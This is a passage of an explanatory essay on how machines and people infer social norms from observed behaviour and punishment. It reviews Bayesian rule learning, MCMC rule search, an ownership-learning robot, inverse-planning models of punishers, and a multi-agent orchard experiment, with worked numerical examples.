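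Contrary evidence also comes from outside the study of norms. In experiments with language-like strings of syllables, *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* found no sign that people learn more specific rules more easily. Participants learned a pattern in the first or last syllable better than a pattern of repeated syllables, even though each pattern allowed the same number of strings. Some regularities are easier to notice, and a learner that only counts possibilities won't account for this unless someone builds it into the prior.

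### From event logs to odds

In papers from 2010 and 2013, Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and co-authors inferred rules from punishments using association rule mining, a technique for finding events that tend to occur together. Their program searches a log of events for what usually comes before a punishment. If people on a simulated street are repeatedly punished soon after dropping litter, littering becomes a candidate for a prohibition. An obligation, such as tipping in a restaurant, is harder to find because the offense is a failure to act. The program has to compare punished diners with unpunished ones to identify what the punished diners didn't do.

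Counting in this way makes few assumptions, but the program can easily mistake routine actions for offenses. Every diner who failed to tip also ordered food, so ordering food comes before every punishment too. The program would also learn nothing from a log with no punishments, even if everyone in it had gone out of their way to comply.

Savarimuthu was also one of the researchers who, with Stephen Cranefield, proposed a Bayesian alternative in 2015. The method starts with a complete list of candidate norms and keeps track of the odds of each one against the hypothesis that there is no norm. After every observation, it multiplies those odds by

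P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm).

The top half of the fraction has to allow for people who ignore norms. If a share p of behavior pays no attention to them, then

P(observation | norm) = p × P(observation | no norm) + (1 − p) × P(observation | norm, compliance).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of customers ignore norms, and that without a norm a customer is equally likely to leave by the front or the back. Under a back-door norm, a customer leaves by the back with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95, so each back-door exit multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Each front-door exit multiplies those odds by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and it takes nearly four back-door exits to offset one.

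Sanctions enter the calculation in the same way. Say that regulars hiss at half of all violations if the norm exists, and that 1% of customers who leave by the front get hissed at for some other reason if it doesn't. A front-door exit followed by a hiss multiplies the odds by 0.1 × 50 = 5. If nobody reacts, it multiplies them by only about 0.05. Whether a violation strengthens or weakens the case for a norm thus depends on how the onlookers respond. (The sum treats a hiss as a plain signal and does not consider why the regulars might be hissing.)

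Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, describe tests of the earlier method. An observer watched a simulated agent make journeys through a network of places. Six kinds of norm could restrict the route, giving 1,932 candidate norms for that network, of which seven were in force. Violations were likely to be seen and punished.

The researchers scored the method by the behavior it would lead to, since differently worded norms can permit the same journeys. Precision is roughly the share of journeys permitted by the learned norms that the real norms also permit. Recall is the share of journeys permitted by the real norms that the learned norms also permit. Precision was 65% and recall 96% when agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, and 67% and 85% when they ignored them 30% of the time. In both cases, about a third of the journeys that the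 learned norms permitted would have broken a real norm. Cranefield and Dhiman still call these results vastly better than those of Savarimuthu's data mining and a method based on recognizing agents' plans.

### A robot that learns who owns what

Some norms depend on facts that a learner cannot see. A robot may know that it must not throw away other people's belongings, but this rule is of little use if it doesn't know what belongs to whom. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns both the rules and who owns what. In their example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug is Casey's and that this is why it should leave the mug alone.

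The system represents its norms as short rules, such as one that forbids throwing away an object that someone owns. Anything not forbidden is allowed. Because ownership is often uncertain, the rules apply by degrees. If the system calculates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to someone, it assigns the same probability to the rule against throwing the wallet away applying, and compares that figure with a threshold set by the user.

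People teach the robot mainly by telling it what it may or may not do with particular objects. When the robot is told not to throw away a certain object, its program starts with the broadest rule, which forbids throwing anything away. It then adds conditions, such as "if someone owns it" or "if it is red", to find a version that still covers this object but covers as few permitted objects as possible. When the robot is told that an action is permitted, the program finds any rule that wrongly forbids the action and adds an exception, while trying to keep the prohibitions it has already been given. This part of the system uses a scoring function, with no prior over rules. A person can also state a rule directly, and the program narrows that rule if it conflicts with earlier examples.

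The robot uses Bayes' rule to work out who owns what. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a mug belongs to someone, and the only rule it knows against throwing mugs away applies to things with owners. If someone stops it from throwing the mug away, the probability of an owner rises to 100%. But if the mug is red and the robot already knows a rule against throwing red things away, that rule already explains the intervention, so the probability stays at 30%. The robot can also guess owners from where an object is, what color it is and who last touched it.

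These two kinds of learning can interfere with each other. If someone unexpectedly forbids an action, there may be an owner the robot hasn't identified, or there may be a rule it hasn't learned. Tan and colleagues write that the system would ideally weigh both explanations together by Bayesian inference, but they had no principled way to assign prior probabilities to rules. As a rule of thumb, their robot instead looks for new rules only if the ones it has conflict with more than 10% of its instructions, and otherwise revises its estimate of who the owner is.

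The system was tested in a simulation with 20 colored blocks. Three agents owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The hidden norms forbade throwing away any block that had an owner, picking up one particular agent's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The table shows how accurately the learned rules predicted what was allowed. A learner that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58%.

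| Share of permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

When the robot knew for certain who owned each object and had at least half the permissions, the rules it learned generally meant much the same as the real ones. With less or noisier information, the learned rules often meant something quite different, though they still correctly predicted more than three-quarters of the permissions. In another test, the robot had to throw away every object the norms allowed it to, and it was corrected after each mistake. It made about 6 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed it could throw everything away.

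Corrections like these are much richer evidence than a newcomer usually gets, because people tell the robot which actions are permitted as well as which are forbidden, and sometimes explain why. The system learns only about its own actions, not from watching how people treat one another's things. It also accepts what people say as true. In a demonstration on a real robot, one user asked it to throw away an object that it had classed as someone else's, and it refused. When he claimed that the object was his alone, the robot threw it away.

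### Searching an endless list of rules

Two years later, Cranefield and Dhiman used a grammar to obtain the kind of prior that Tan and colleagues had lacked. Their test scenario is loosely based on the ownership robot but has no owners. A simulated robot arm has to clear blocks of different shapes and colors from part of a table, and can put each block in one of three zones. A hidden norm may restrict where blocks go.

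Their grammar gives a prior probability of 0.5 to there being no norm. Otherwise, it produces a prohibition or an obligation, possibly with a permission that makes an exception to it. Because an obligation can depend on a series of earlier moves of any length, the list of candidates is infinite. The 2015 method needs the whole list in advance, so it can be used only if the list is cut short. The grammar gives higher priors to shorter conditions and to more general terms, such as "any color" rather than "green".

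To search this endless list, they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a set of possibilities by a random walk. They based their version on a technique for generating computer programs. The walk goes like this:

1. Generate a random rule N from the grammar.
2. Pick a random part of N and replace it with a new part from the grammar. For example, the change might turn "green" into "any color" or add a condition. The result is a proposed rule N*.
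3. Calculate r = [P(D | N*) × P(N*) / J(N* | N)] / [P(D | N) × P(N) / J(N | N*)], where J is the probability of proposing one rule from the other.
4. If r is at least 1, move to N*. Otherwise, move to N* with probability r or stay at N. Then go back to step 2.

The walk tends to move toward rules that combine a high prior with a good fit, but it sometimes accepts a worse rule, which helps it escape dead ends. If it runs long enough, the share of time it spends at each rule approaches that rule's posterior probability. Cranefield and Dhiman added a tenfold penalty for rules that explain the robot's behavior no better than having no norm.

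In this scenario the observer sees what the robot does but no punishments, and the size principle favors rules that forbid a lot, whereas with punished violations it favors rules that forbid little. If a norm permits the robot to put a block in any of k zones, each permitted zone has a probability of 1/k. Suppose the robot puts four consecutive blocks in zone 2. A norm that always requires zone 2 predicts this 81 times as well as no norm does, because a robot without a norm would choose each of the three zones a third of the time. A learner who sees both compliance and punished violations therefore has evidence against rules that forbid too little and rules that forbid too much.

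In the main test, the hidden norm said that after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could also go in zone 3. The researchers varied how often the robot ignored the norm, from never to 55% of the time, and ran three trials at each level. At levels up to 25%, the search could identify the true norm, or an equivalent one, as the most probable. At 25% and above, "no norm" sometimes ranked as most probable. It was the better explanation of what the observer had seen, because so much of the behavior was unconstrained.

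The researchers also measured how well an agent would behave if it adopted the rule on which the search had spent the most time. Precision ranged from 77% to 98% and recall from 88% to 98%. Even when the robot ignored the norm 55% of the time, precision was 82% and recall was 94%. However, the norm applies only after a red block has gone into zone 1, so an agent unaware of the norm would also comply much of the time by chance. Without a score for such an agent, it is hard to say how much of the precision comes from learning.

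On the earlier journey test, the random search did about as well as the 2015 method when agents almost always followed the norms, with slightly higher precision (68%) and lower recall (90%). When agents ignored the norms 30% of the time, it did somewhat worse on both measures. The new method can consider a much larger range of possible rules, but it is somewhat less accurate where a short list would have been enough.

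The method's estimates of each rule's probability are also unreliable, because they come from the share of time its walks spend at that rule, and the walks may not have settled. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten separate walks per trial and checked whether they were settling on the same distribution, using a statistic that should fall toward 1. On average, it rose from 1.05 to 1.24, so the walks had not settled. The method can still find a good rule, because it can calculate the prior and likelihood of any rule it visits and pick the best.

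Some rules fit equally well no matter how long the search runs. If the only green block on the table is square, a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 has the same effect as a ban on putting any green block there. The more general ban ranks higher because the grammar gives "any shape" a higher prior than "square", but this choice can't be tested until someone adds a green block of another shape, such as a triangle.

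### Where the words come from

Each of these methods starts with more information than a newcomer has. The table lists what the learner sees in the main tests and what the designers supply.

| Method | Evidence | How it chooses | What the designers supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log mining | Events and punishments | Finds what tends to precede a punishment | Names for events and a way to recognize punishments |
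| Odds updating | Journeys and punishments | Multiplies the odds of each candidate | A full list of candidates and the rates of non-compliance and punishment |
| Ownership robot | Instructions about particular objects | Adds conditions that fit the instructions | Actions, object properties, the idea of ownership and score thresholds |
| Grammar search | Observed behavior | Compares rules on a random walk | Parts of rules, their probabilities and the rate of non-compliance |

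The methods differ most in how many rules they can consider, but all of them depend on someone choosing the vocabulary. Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar can express endless combinations of color, shape, zone and earlier moves, but it has no term for weight. If the real norm kept heavy blocks out of zone 3, the search would pick the closest rule it could express, perhaps one about red blocks if most of the heavy ones were red. More data of the same kind would only increase the learner's confidence in that rule, which could predict behavior well for a long time and then fail on the first light red block.

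Tan and colleagues' robot works out which agent owns which block, but its programmers also gave it the concept of ownership and a list of potential owners. Tan and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn to recognize new actions and objects and select relevant features automatically. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also give their simulated learners the building blocks of the rules.

A language model could propose candidate rules in ordinary words, which would give the learner a far larger vocabulary than any hand-written grammar. In the random walk, the model could take over step 2 by reading a description of what happened and suggesting a new rule. The learner would still use steps 3 and 4 to decide whether to accept it. In the café example, the model might propose "keep out of places where staff prepare food", which the toy grammar cannot express.

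This would leave two problems. The learner would need a prior over sentences, and one taken from the language model would favor norms that are common in its training text, which doesn't help with an arbitrary norm. The learner would also need to turn each sentence into a likelihood, which requires deciding which acts the sentence forbids. That is easy for "keep out of the kitchen", but for "don't get in the staff's way", the learner would have to know whether a customer who stands by the coffee machine to chat is in the way, which is what a newcomer is trying to find out.

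## What does a punishment tell an observer?

A person chooses to punish, so a sanction is evidence about that person's motives as well as about the punished act. When the café staff told off four customers for going into the kitchen, the newcomer assumed they were enforcing a rule. If the owner snaps at a man who leaves by the front door, the man may have broken a rule, or the owner may dislike him. How much an observer learns about the act depends on what she already believes about the punisher's motives, and vice versa.

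### A model of the punisher

Three cognitive scientists at MIT, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, explain this double inference as inverse planning. They propose that an observer imagines the authority choosing among several responses, one of which is to do nothing. For each response p, the authority adds up three consequences. Leaving out two scaling constants, the sum is

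U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_self × U_self(p).

- U_target is the effect on the person punished. It is zero for doing nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. An authority with a grudge has a negative α_target, one protecting a friend has a positive α_target, and an impartial one has an α_target near zero.
- U_justice is highest when the punishment is in proportion to the wrongness of the act, and falls as the response becomes too lenient or too harsh. α_justice is how much the authority cares about this.
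- U_self is what the authority personally gains or loses by the response, and α_self is how selfish the authority is.

The authority picks response p with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(p)), so better responses are more likely but never certain. The observer then works backward with Bayes' rule:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives),

where the motives are the three α weights. Wrongness enters the sum only through U_justice. If an authority cared nothing for proportion, its choices would therefore carry no information about the act. The formula describes what observers suppose about authorities, and the model can predict observers well even if authorities actually decide in some other way.

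### One scolding, four owners

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that leaving by the front is wrong. The owner can scold the man or do nothing, and neither choice affects the owner's own payoff. Scolding lowers the man's welfare by 1 unit. U_justice is 0 if the response fits the act and −1 if it doesn't, and β is 1. A fair owner puts a weight of 3 on justice, and an unfair one puts 0.5 on it. An owner who likes the man puts a weight of 3 on his welfare, and one who dislikes him puts −3 on it.

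Suppose the owner is fair and has no feelings about the man. If the act is wrong, scolding scores 0 and doing nothing scores −3, so he scolds with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. If the act is harmless, the scores are reversed and he scolds only 5% of the time. Seeing him scold therefore multiplies an observer's odds that the act is wrong by about 20. An unfair owner who dislikes the man would scold him 97% of the time for a wrong act and 92% of the time for a harmless one, so his scolding barely changes the observer's odds.

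| Owner | Scolds if the act is wrong | Scolds if it is harmless | Newcomer's belief after a scolding | Her belief if he does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, neutral | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |
| Fair, likes the man | 50% | 0.2% | 98% | 11% |
| Fair, dislikes the man | 99.8% | 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| Unfair, dislikes the man | 97% | 92% | 21% | 9% |

Depending on who delivers it, the same scolding can raise the observer's confidence from 20% to 83% or barely change it, to 21%. The scolding is most informative when it comes from a fair owner who would have preferred not to scold the man.

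### What people infer

In an earlier paper, also called *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) tested a version of the model that left out self-interest on 100 American adults. On stories not used to fit it, the model explained 95% of the variance in average judgments of wrongness, 81% in those of the authority's concern for justice, and 70% in those of the authority's bias.

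The 2025 paper used six stories about imaginary societies. In one, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Because the acts and penalties were unfamiliar, the researchers could control what participants believed beforehand. Participants rated the act's wrongness and the authority's bias, selfishness and concern for justice on seven-point scales, before and after learning what the authority did.

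In the first study (358 people), some stories described the authority as caring about justice and left the act unexplained. Participants rated the act in these stories about 1.3 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the gap was about 0.7 points. Radkani and colleagues describe this as a failure to communicate wrongness, but about half of the effect remained. The contrast is much smaller than in the café table, perhaps because an authority indifferent to justice is less suspect than one with a grudge.

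Participants also drew conclusions about the authority. If they already knew the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing. If they knew it was harmless, they rated the punisher about 1.5 points less concerned with justice. They thought an authority who punished a harmless act was biased against the target, and one who ignored a wrong act was biased in the target's favor.

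The second study (535 people) varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished the target or a competitor did not, as in the café table. The third study (361 people) varied whether punishing harmed or benefited the authority. Authorities who acted against their own interests seemed less selfish.

Radkani and colleagues predicted the results of these two studies with parameters they had fitted only to the first. They compared the predictions with those of simpler models, which estimated each judgment separately. Some of these models used only the harm to the target, and others also used the authority's own gains and losses. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and the average changes in participants' beliefs.

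| Judgment | Full model, study 1 | Full model, studies 2 and 3 | Better of two simpler models, studies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The low figure for selfishness in study 1 is unsurprising, because the authority lost nothing by punishing. In study 3, participants also took unjust decisions as a sign of selfishness, which the model does not capture. The correlations are based on averages over many people, so they don't show how well the model would predict any one person's beliefs. All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and the studies measured their beliefs about invented societies, not how they would behave in a real one.

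### How two observers draw apart

Suppose a regular is 90% sure that leaving by the front is wrong, while a tourist thinks the chance is only 10%. Neither wants to prejudge the owner, so both think he is equally likely to be fair and neutral or to be unfair and dislike the man. The owner then scolds the man on four visits.

The regular ends up 95% sure that the act is wrong and 46% sure that the owner is fair. The tourist's belief that the act is wrong rises only to 21%, and his belief that the owner is fair falls from 50% to 10%. Their disagreement about the door now extends to the owner, although they saw the same events and both reasoned correctly. More scoldings of this man would do little to resolve this, because a grudge explains them as well as a rule does. But if the owner scolded one of his own friends for leaving by the front, the tourist's belief that the act is wrong would rise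 to about 71%.

In a fourth study by Radkani and colleagues, people drew different conclusions from the same punishments depending on what they already believed. Each participant watched an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 57 people had read that daxing was harmful, while a group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but believed the authority was just. These two groups ended up with much the same views. Another 56 people had read that daxing was harmless. After the four punishments, they still differed from the first group by 2 points on how wrong daxing was, and had come to differ by about 1.7 points on how just the authority was.

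Punishment never made these participants think better of the act, but it may do so outside the laboratory. Radkani and Saxe cite a 2005 study of music file sharing by Depoorter and Vanneste. When penalties were more severe, young adults who had never shared files thought file sharing more unethical, while those who had shared files thought it less unethical.

### Punishing in front of an audience

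Punishers often know that others are judging them. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, added a reputation term to a similar utility function:

α_reputation × P(desired impression | p).

The punisher works out what an audience would infer from each response. Someone who wants to look unselfish will be more willing to punish at a personal cost, and more hesitant to punish for a small payment, because taking the money would look bad.

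The model reproduces findings from three earlier papers. People punished a selfish stranger more often when someone who would later decide whether to trust them was watching. They punished less often if they had already had a chance to show generosity by helping someone. Offering a small payment for punishing made people less willing to do it, though in one imagined workplace case a very large payment restored their willingness. The researchers chose the parameters by hand, so the simulations show only that the model can produce these patterns, not that it would have predicted them.

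A regular who hisses at someone in a full café may be doing it to look public-spirited. The hiss can still be good evidence of a norm, because to impress the audience he has to pick an act he expects them to condemn. It is weaker evidence that he minds the act himself.

### A message or a penalty?

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special* that psychologists have often assumed people learn from social rewards and punishments through the same mechanisms as from any other good or bad outcome. On that view, a scolding teaches someone to avoid the front door as a burn teaches him to avoid a hot stove. Alternatively, people may use punishment to send a message and expect the recipient to work out what it means.

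The two views imply different learners. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, formalized both. A reward-maximizing learner treats the feedback f as reward and tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. A learner that treats feedback as a signal instead asks which target behavior π* the teacher has in mind:

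P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*),

where sᵢ and aᵢ are the situation and action that drew feedback fᵢ.

To find out which kind of learner people expect, Ho and colleagues asked 39 participants to train cartoon dogs on a three-by-three grid. The dogs had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. After each step, participants chose feedback on a scale that ran from a mild shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. Rewarding every correct step makes sense if the dog treats feedback as a message, but it gives a reward-maximizing dog a reason never to enter the house, because the dog can collect more treats by returning to the start and walking the path again.

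Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would have rewarded at least one such loop, even when the treats and scoldings were weighed by the participants' own judgments of which mixtures a dog would enjoy. A six-step loop through the garden earned an average of 1.2 units, on a scale where the largest treat was worth 1. The result held for another 80 participants, who gave either only physical or only verbal feedback.

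When people trained a single dog that improved over time, they gradually reduced the rewards for correct steps, though not to zero. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the total reward from the six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero.

Participants in the first experiment also gave different kinds of feedback. Fifteen mostly signaled whether each step was correct. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which neither theory had predicted. The second group's feedback might be more useful for learning norms, because it shows which places are permitted or forbidden rather than which route is best.

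People also seem to expect punishment to work as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect harmless punishments that communicate something to be as effective as harmful ones, though this doesn't establish that they are. *Undoing harm* (Mott and Solomon, 2025) distinguishes punishments that seek to harm a person from those directed at the act. When a recipient mistook one kind for the other, participants predicted his future behavior from the kind he thought he had received.

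There is also some evidence that learners infer preferences from feedback. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), participants learned from a teacher's feedback how to respond to unfair offers. A model that inferred the teacher's preferences fitted their choices better than three versions of reinforcement learning. But people also punish for reasons other than communication. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which victims were more satisfied if the offender understood why he was being punished, and others in which people punished without communicating anything.

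A newcomer who treated sanctions as plain reward would get several things wrong in the café. She would ignore a raised eyebrow whenever she was in a hurry, because it barely bothers her. She would learn that using the front door is fine when nobody is looking. A hiss from a man with a grudge would deter her as much as an equally unpleasant one from a fair-minded regular. A classifier trained on public sanctions could learn which acts draw punishment, but it would also need information about the punishers to discount punishments motivated by grudges.

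### Silence, withdrawal and mockery

Some sanctions consist of not doing something, and observers can recognize them only if they know what people normally do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regulars normally greet the newcomer 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time after she has offended them. One missing greeting then multiplies the odds that she has offended them by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. If the regulars are more reserved, and greet her 20% of the time normally and 5% of the time after an offense, a missing greeting multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2.

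Withdrawal is harder to interpret because it may come long after the act. If a regular stops sharing his table with the newcomer a week later, anything she did that week could be the reason. He may also have moved for his own comfort, which the model would represent as a large U_self and no judgment about her behavior.

An observer who sees mockery can't be sure what it was meant to do to its target. People who laugh at a man for leaving by the wrong door may be friends showing affection or rivals trying to humiliate him, so the observer needs to know how they usually treat one another. Asking them may not settle it, because people often enforce norms they struggle to justify in words, as Leibo and colleagues note.

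### When nothing happens

If nobody ever leaves by the front, nobody gets hissed at for it, whether or not there is a norm. The absence of punishment becomes informative only once someone has done the act, and then it depends on who saw it. Let q be the probability that someone saw the act, r the probability that onlookers who saw it would react if it broke a norm, and f the probability that they would react if it didn't. A lack of reaction multiplies the odds of a norm by

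(1 − q × r) / (1 − q × f).

The table applies this to a newcomer who starts at 50%, with f at 1%. It leaves out what the exit itself shows about the norm.

| What happened | q | r | Belief in the norm afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw | 0 | any | 50% |
| Someone probably didn't see | 0.1 | 0.9 | 48% |
| Tolerant regulars saw | 1 | 0.2 | 45% |
| Strict regulars saw | 1 | 0.9 | 9% |

If the regulars are tolerant, seeing them ignore ten separate violations would lower her belief to about 11%, almost as low as seeing strict regulars ignore one. As with the back-door exits, this assumes that the decisions are independent. They aren't if everyone kept quiet because the man who left by the front was the owner's violent brother.

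When an onlooker sees a violation and does nothing, observers draw conclusions about him as well as about the act. In the 2023 experiment, beliefs about an authority changed most when it left a very harmful act unpunished. Radkani and Saxe point out that an authority may be lenient because of extenuating circumstances, while observers conclude that it doesn't care enough about justice. The onlooker could also be sparing a friend, as in the second row of the owners' table, where doing nothing lowers the newcomer's belief only from 20% to 11%. Or he may lack the power to punish, a factor the 2025 model leaves out.

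The other onlookers may help her decide between these explanations. Radkani and Saxe note that people sometimes punish those who fail to punish. If the owner lets the man go unpunished and three customers then grumble at the owner, she has good evidence of a norm.

A lack of punishment doesn't show that people approve of an act, either. The regulars may all dislike front-door exits and keep it to themselves. But if they have watched hundreds of people leave that way and never reacted, though they had nothing to fear from objecting, then there is no norm against it, at least if a norm must be backed by people's reactions.

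## Can a newcomer learn a whole system of norms by watching?

A café usually has several rules. The regulars may leave by the back, stay out of the kitchen, refill the milk jug and give up the window table at lunch. A newcomer sees all of this mixed together in a single morning, and may not see anyone punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether a simulated newcomer could learn several norms at once under these conditions, only from other agents' behavior.

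Their learner starts by assuming that the others all follow a single set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. They call this strong assumption shared normativity. It extends Tan and Ong's idea of a shared constraint, which covered one norm and two people, to a whole system of norms and everyone the learner watches.

### Adding norms to a Markov game

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their framework a norm-augmented Markov game. It has the usual states, actions and individual rewards of a Markov game, plus:

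- A space of possible norms, each one a function ν that marks an agent's history as compliant (0) or not (1). A set N of norms is a normative system.
- A prior for each agent. This is the probability, in that agent's view, that the population complies with ν at least a share 1 − ε of the time. The prior of a set of norms is the product of its members' priors.
- A cost C(ν) that each agent attaches to violating ν.

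An agent with history h then maximizes its ordinary reward R minus the violation costs it expects. The paper's formula sums over sets of norms, which amounts to

R′ = R − Σ P(ν | h) × C(ν) × ν(h).

A customer who is 40% sure of the back-door norm and counts breaking it as a loss of 1 expects to lose 0.4 by leaving through the front. She would do so only if the short cut gained her more than 0.4. The designers build this aversion to breaking norms into their agents, so the experiments do not explain why anyone would care about complying.

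The paper defines a normative equilibrium as a state in which all the agents have come to hold nearly the same beliefs about the norms, expect to comply with them at least 1 − ε of the time, and have no reason to deviate. High enough violation costs will keep a set of norms stable once the agents are sure enough of it. This holds whatever the norms are for, so a pointless rule can be as stable as a useful one.

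The test world is an orchard beside a river. Apples grow back faster when more apples surround them, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory, which nothing physically protects, and one of three visible roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". Eating an apple adds 1 to an agent's reward, and every action subtracts 0.01.

### Rules and plans

The framework represents prohibitions and obligations in logical notation. The ban on taking apples from other agents' land forbids agent m to move to square c, written Move(m, c), when the square has an apple and belongs to another agent, written Apple(c) ∧ Foreign(c). The cleaner's obligation applies when Dirt(r) > 0.3 and requires the cleaner to achieve Cleaned(m, r) within 20 steps.

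Prohibitions are easy to plan around because an agent can check each move by itself. The agent estimates the value of an action a in a situation s as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)],

where T is the probability of ending up in situation s′, R includes the penalty for breaking a prohibition, V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′, and γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. The penalty is 1, so a prohibition exactly cancels the appeal of an apple.

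Obligations stretch over many steps, which makes them much harder to include in this calculation, so the agents ignore each one until it is triggered. A cleaner will wander to the far end of the orchard while the river is 29% dirty. When the dirt passes 30%, the cleaner stops collecting apples and plans the most efficient way to clean the river while still respecting the prohibitions. If several obligations are pending, the agent works through them in the order they arose.

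An agent that is unsure of the norms can act in one of two ways. With thresholding, it obeys every norm it considers at least 95% likely and disregards the others. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random in proportion to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. Sampling therefore leads an agent to sometimes obey norms it is unsure about, which matters in the later experiments.

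### Updating beliefs one norm at a time

An agent learns by estimating how likely the others' actions would be if a given norm were in force. It assumes that the others plan as just described and that they already know the norms for certain. The second assumption is often false, since other agents may also be guessing, but it means the learner doesn't have to work out what everyone else believes. Wynn and colleagues simplify the task for their language-model newcomers in the same way, by telling them that the other agents know the norm.

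The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so better actions are more likely. Suppose an agent stands next to an apple on a neighbor's land and can take it or step elsewhere. Looking just one move ahead, the apple is worth 0.99 and stepping elsewhere −0.01. Without a norm, the agent takes the apple with probability 73%. With a norm against it, the two options are worth the same, and the probability falls to 50%. An agent that leaves the apple alone therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.50 / 0.27, or about 1.9, while one that takes it multiplies them by about 0.7. The learner gives every candidate a prior of 5%, so ten apples left alone would carry its belief past 95%. (The real calculation looks further ahead and covers more actions.)

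Doing this properly for a whole system would mean weighing every possible combination of norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use 68 candidates, which can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways. They fall back on a standard shortcut, the mean-field approximation, which treats the belief in the whole system as a product of separate beliefs in each norm:

P(ν | new actions) ∝ P(new actions | ν is the only norm) × P(ν).

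The learner now makes 68 small updates instead of a single impossible one, but as a result it can no longer detect when two norms are alternative explanations for the same behavior.

### What 300 steps of watching taught

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of up to five norms. Two were prohibitions, one protecting apples on other agents' land and the other protecting apples in thinly covered patches. The other three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. A norm counted as learned once the learner thought it at least 95% likely. Each condition had 13 runs.

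Recall is the share of real norms that the learner picked up, and precision is the share of its learned norms that were real. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from these averages, of how many false norms the learner had learned by the end.

| Norms in force | Recall | Precision | False norms believed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 11 |
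| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

With two or more norms in force, the learner found over four-fifths of them in 300 steps, while trial-and-error learners have taken millions. But this learner started with a list of candidate norms and a good model of the orchard and the other agents' goals.

The learner's precision was low, but it rose with the number of norms in the community. The last column suggests that it rose because there were more real norms to find, not because the learner did better. The learner picked up roughly ten false norms whether the community had one real norm or five.

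The learner inferred more false norms the longer it watched. With five norms in force, its precision was 0.47 after 75 steps, when its recall was only 0.25. Between steps 150 and 300, it gained about one more real norm and about five more false ones. In a café, such a newcomer would soon know nearly all the rules but would also avoid many things that nobody minds.

### A hard duty that looks like no duty

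The learner fairly consistently missed one real norm, that farmers had to pay cleaners. After 300 steps, its average belief in this norm was only 0.4. To pay, a farmer had to chase a moving cleaner, and often failed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that the learner often took these failures as evidence against the norm.

The problem is how much compliance the learner expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farmer managed to pay in three of ten cases where a payment was due. A learner that expects 95% of payments to happen if the duty exists, and 5% if it doesn't, would cut the odds that the duty exists by a factor of about 130,000. If the learner knew that a willing farmer catches the cleaner to pay them only 30% of the time, the same record would multiply those odds by about 25. A learner that started out 5% confident in the duty would then be 57% confident.

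To make that correction, a learner has to recognize when someone is trying to follow a rule. A farmer who chases a cleaner across the orchard without catching up has technically broken the rule, but the chase is good evidence that he thinks he owes something. As the paper points out, many human duties are hard to fulfill, and people still regard them as binding.

### A state that nobody happens to enter

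Some of the false norms came from the opposite mistake. The learner often concluded that agents must not move at all when the river was more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

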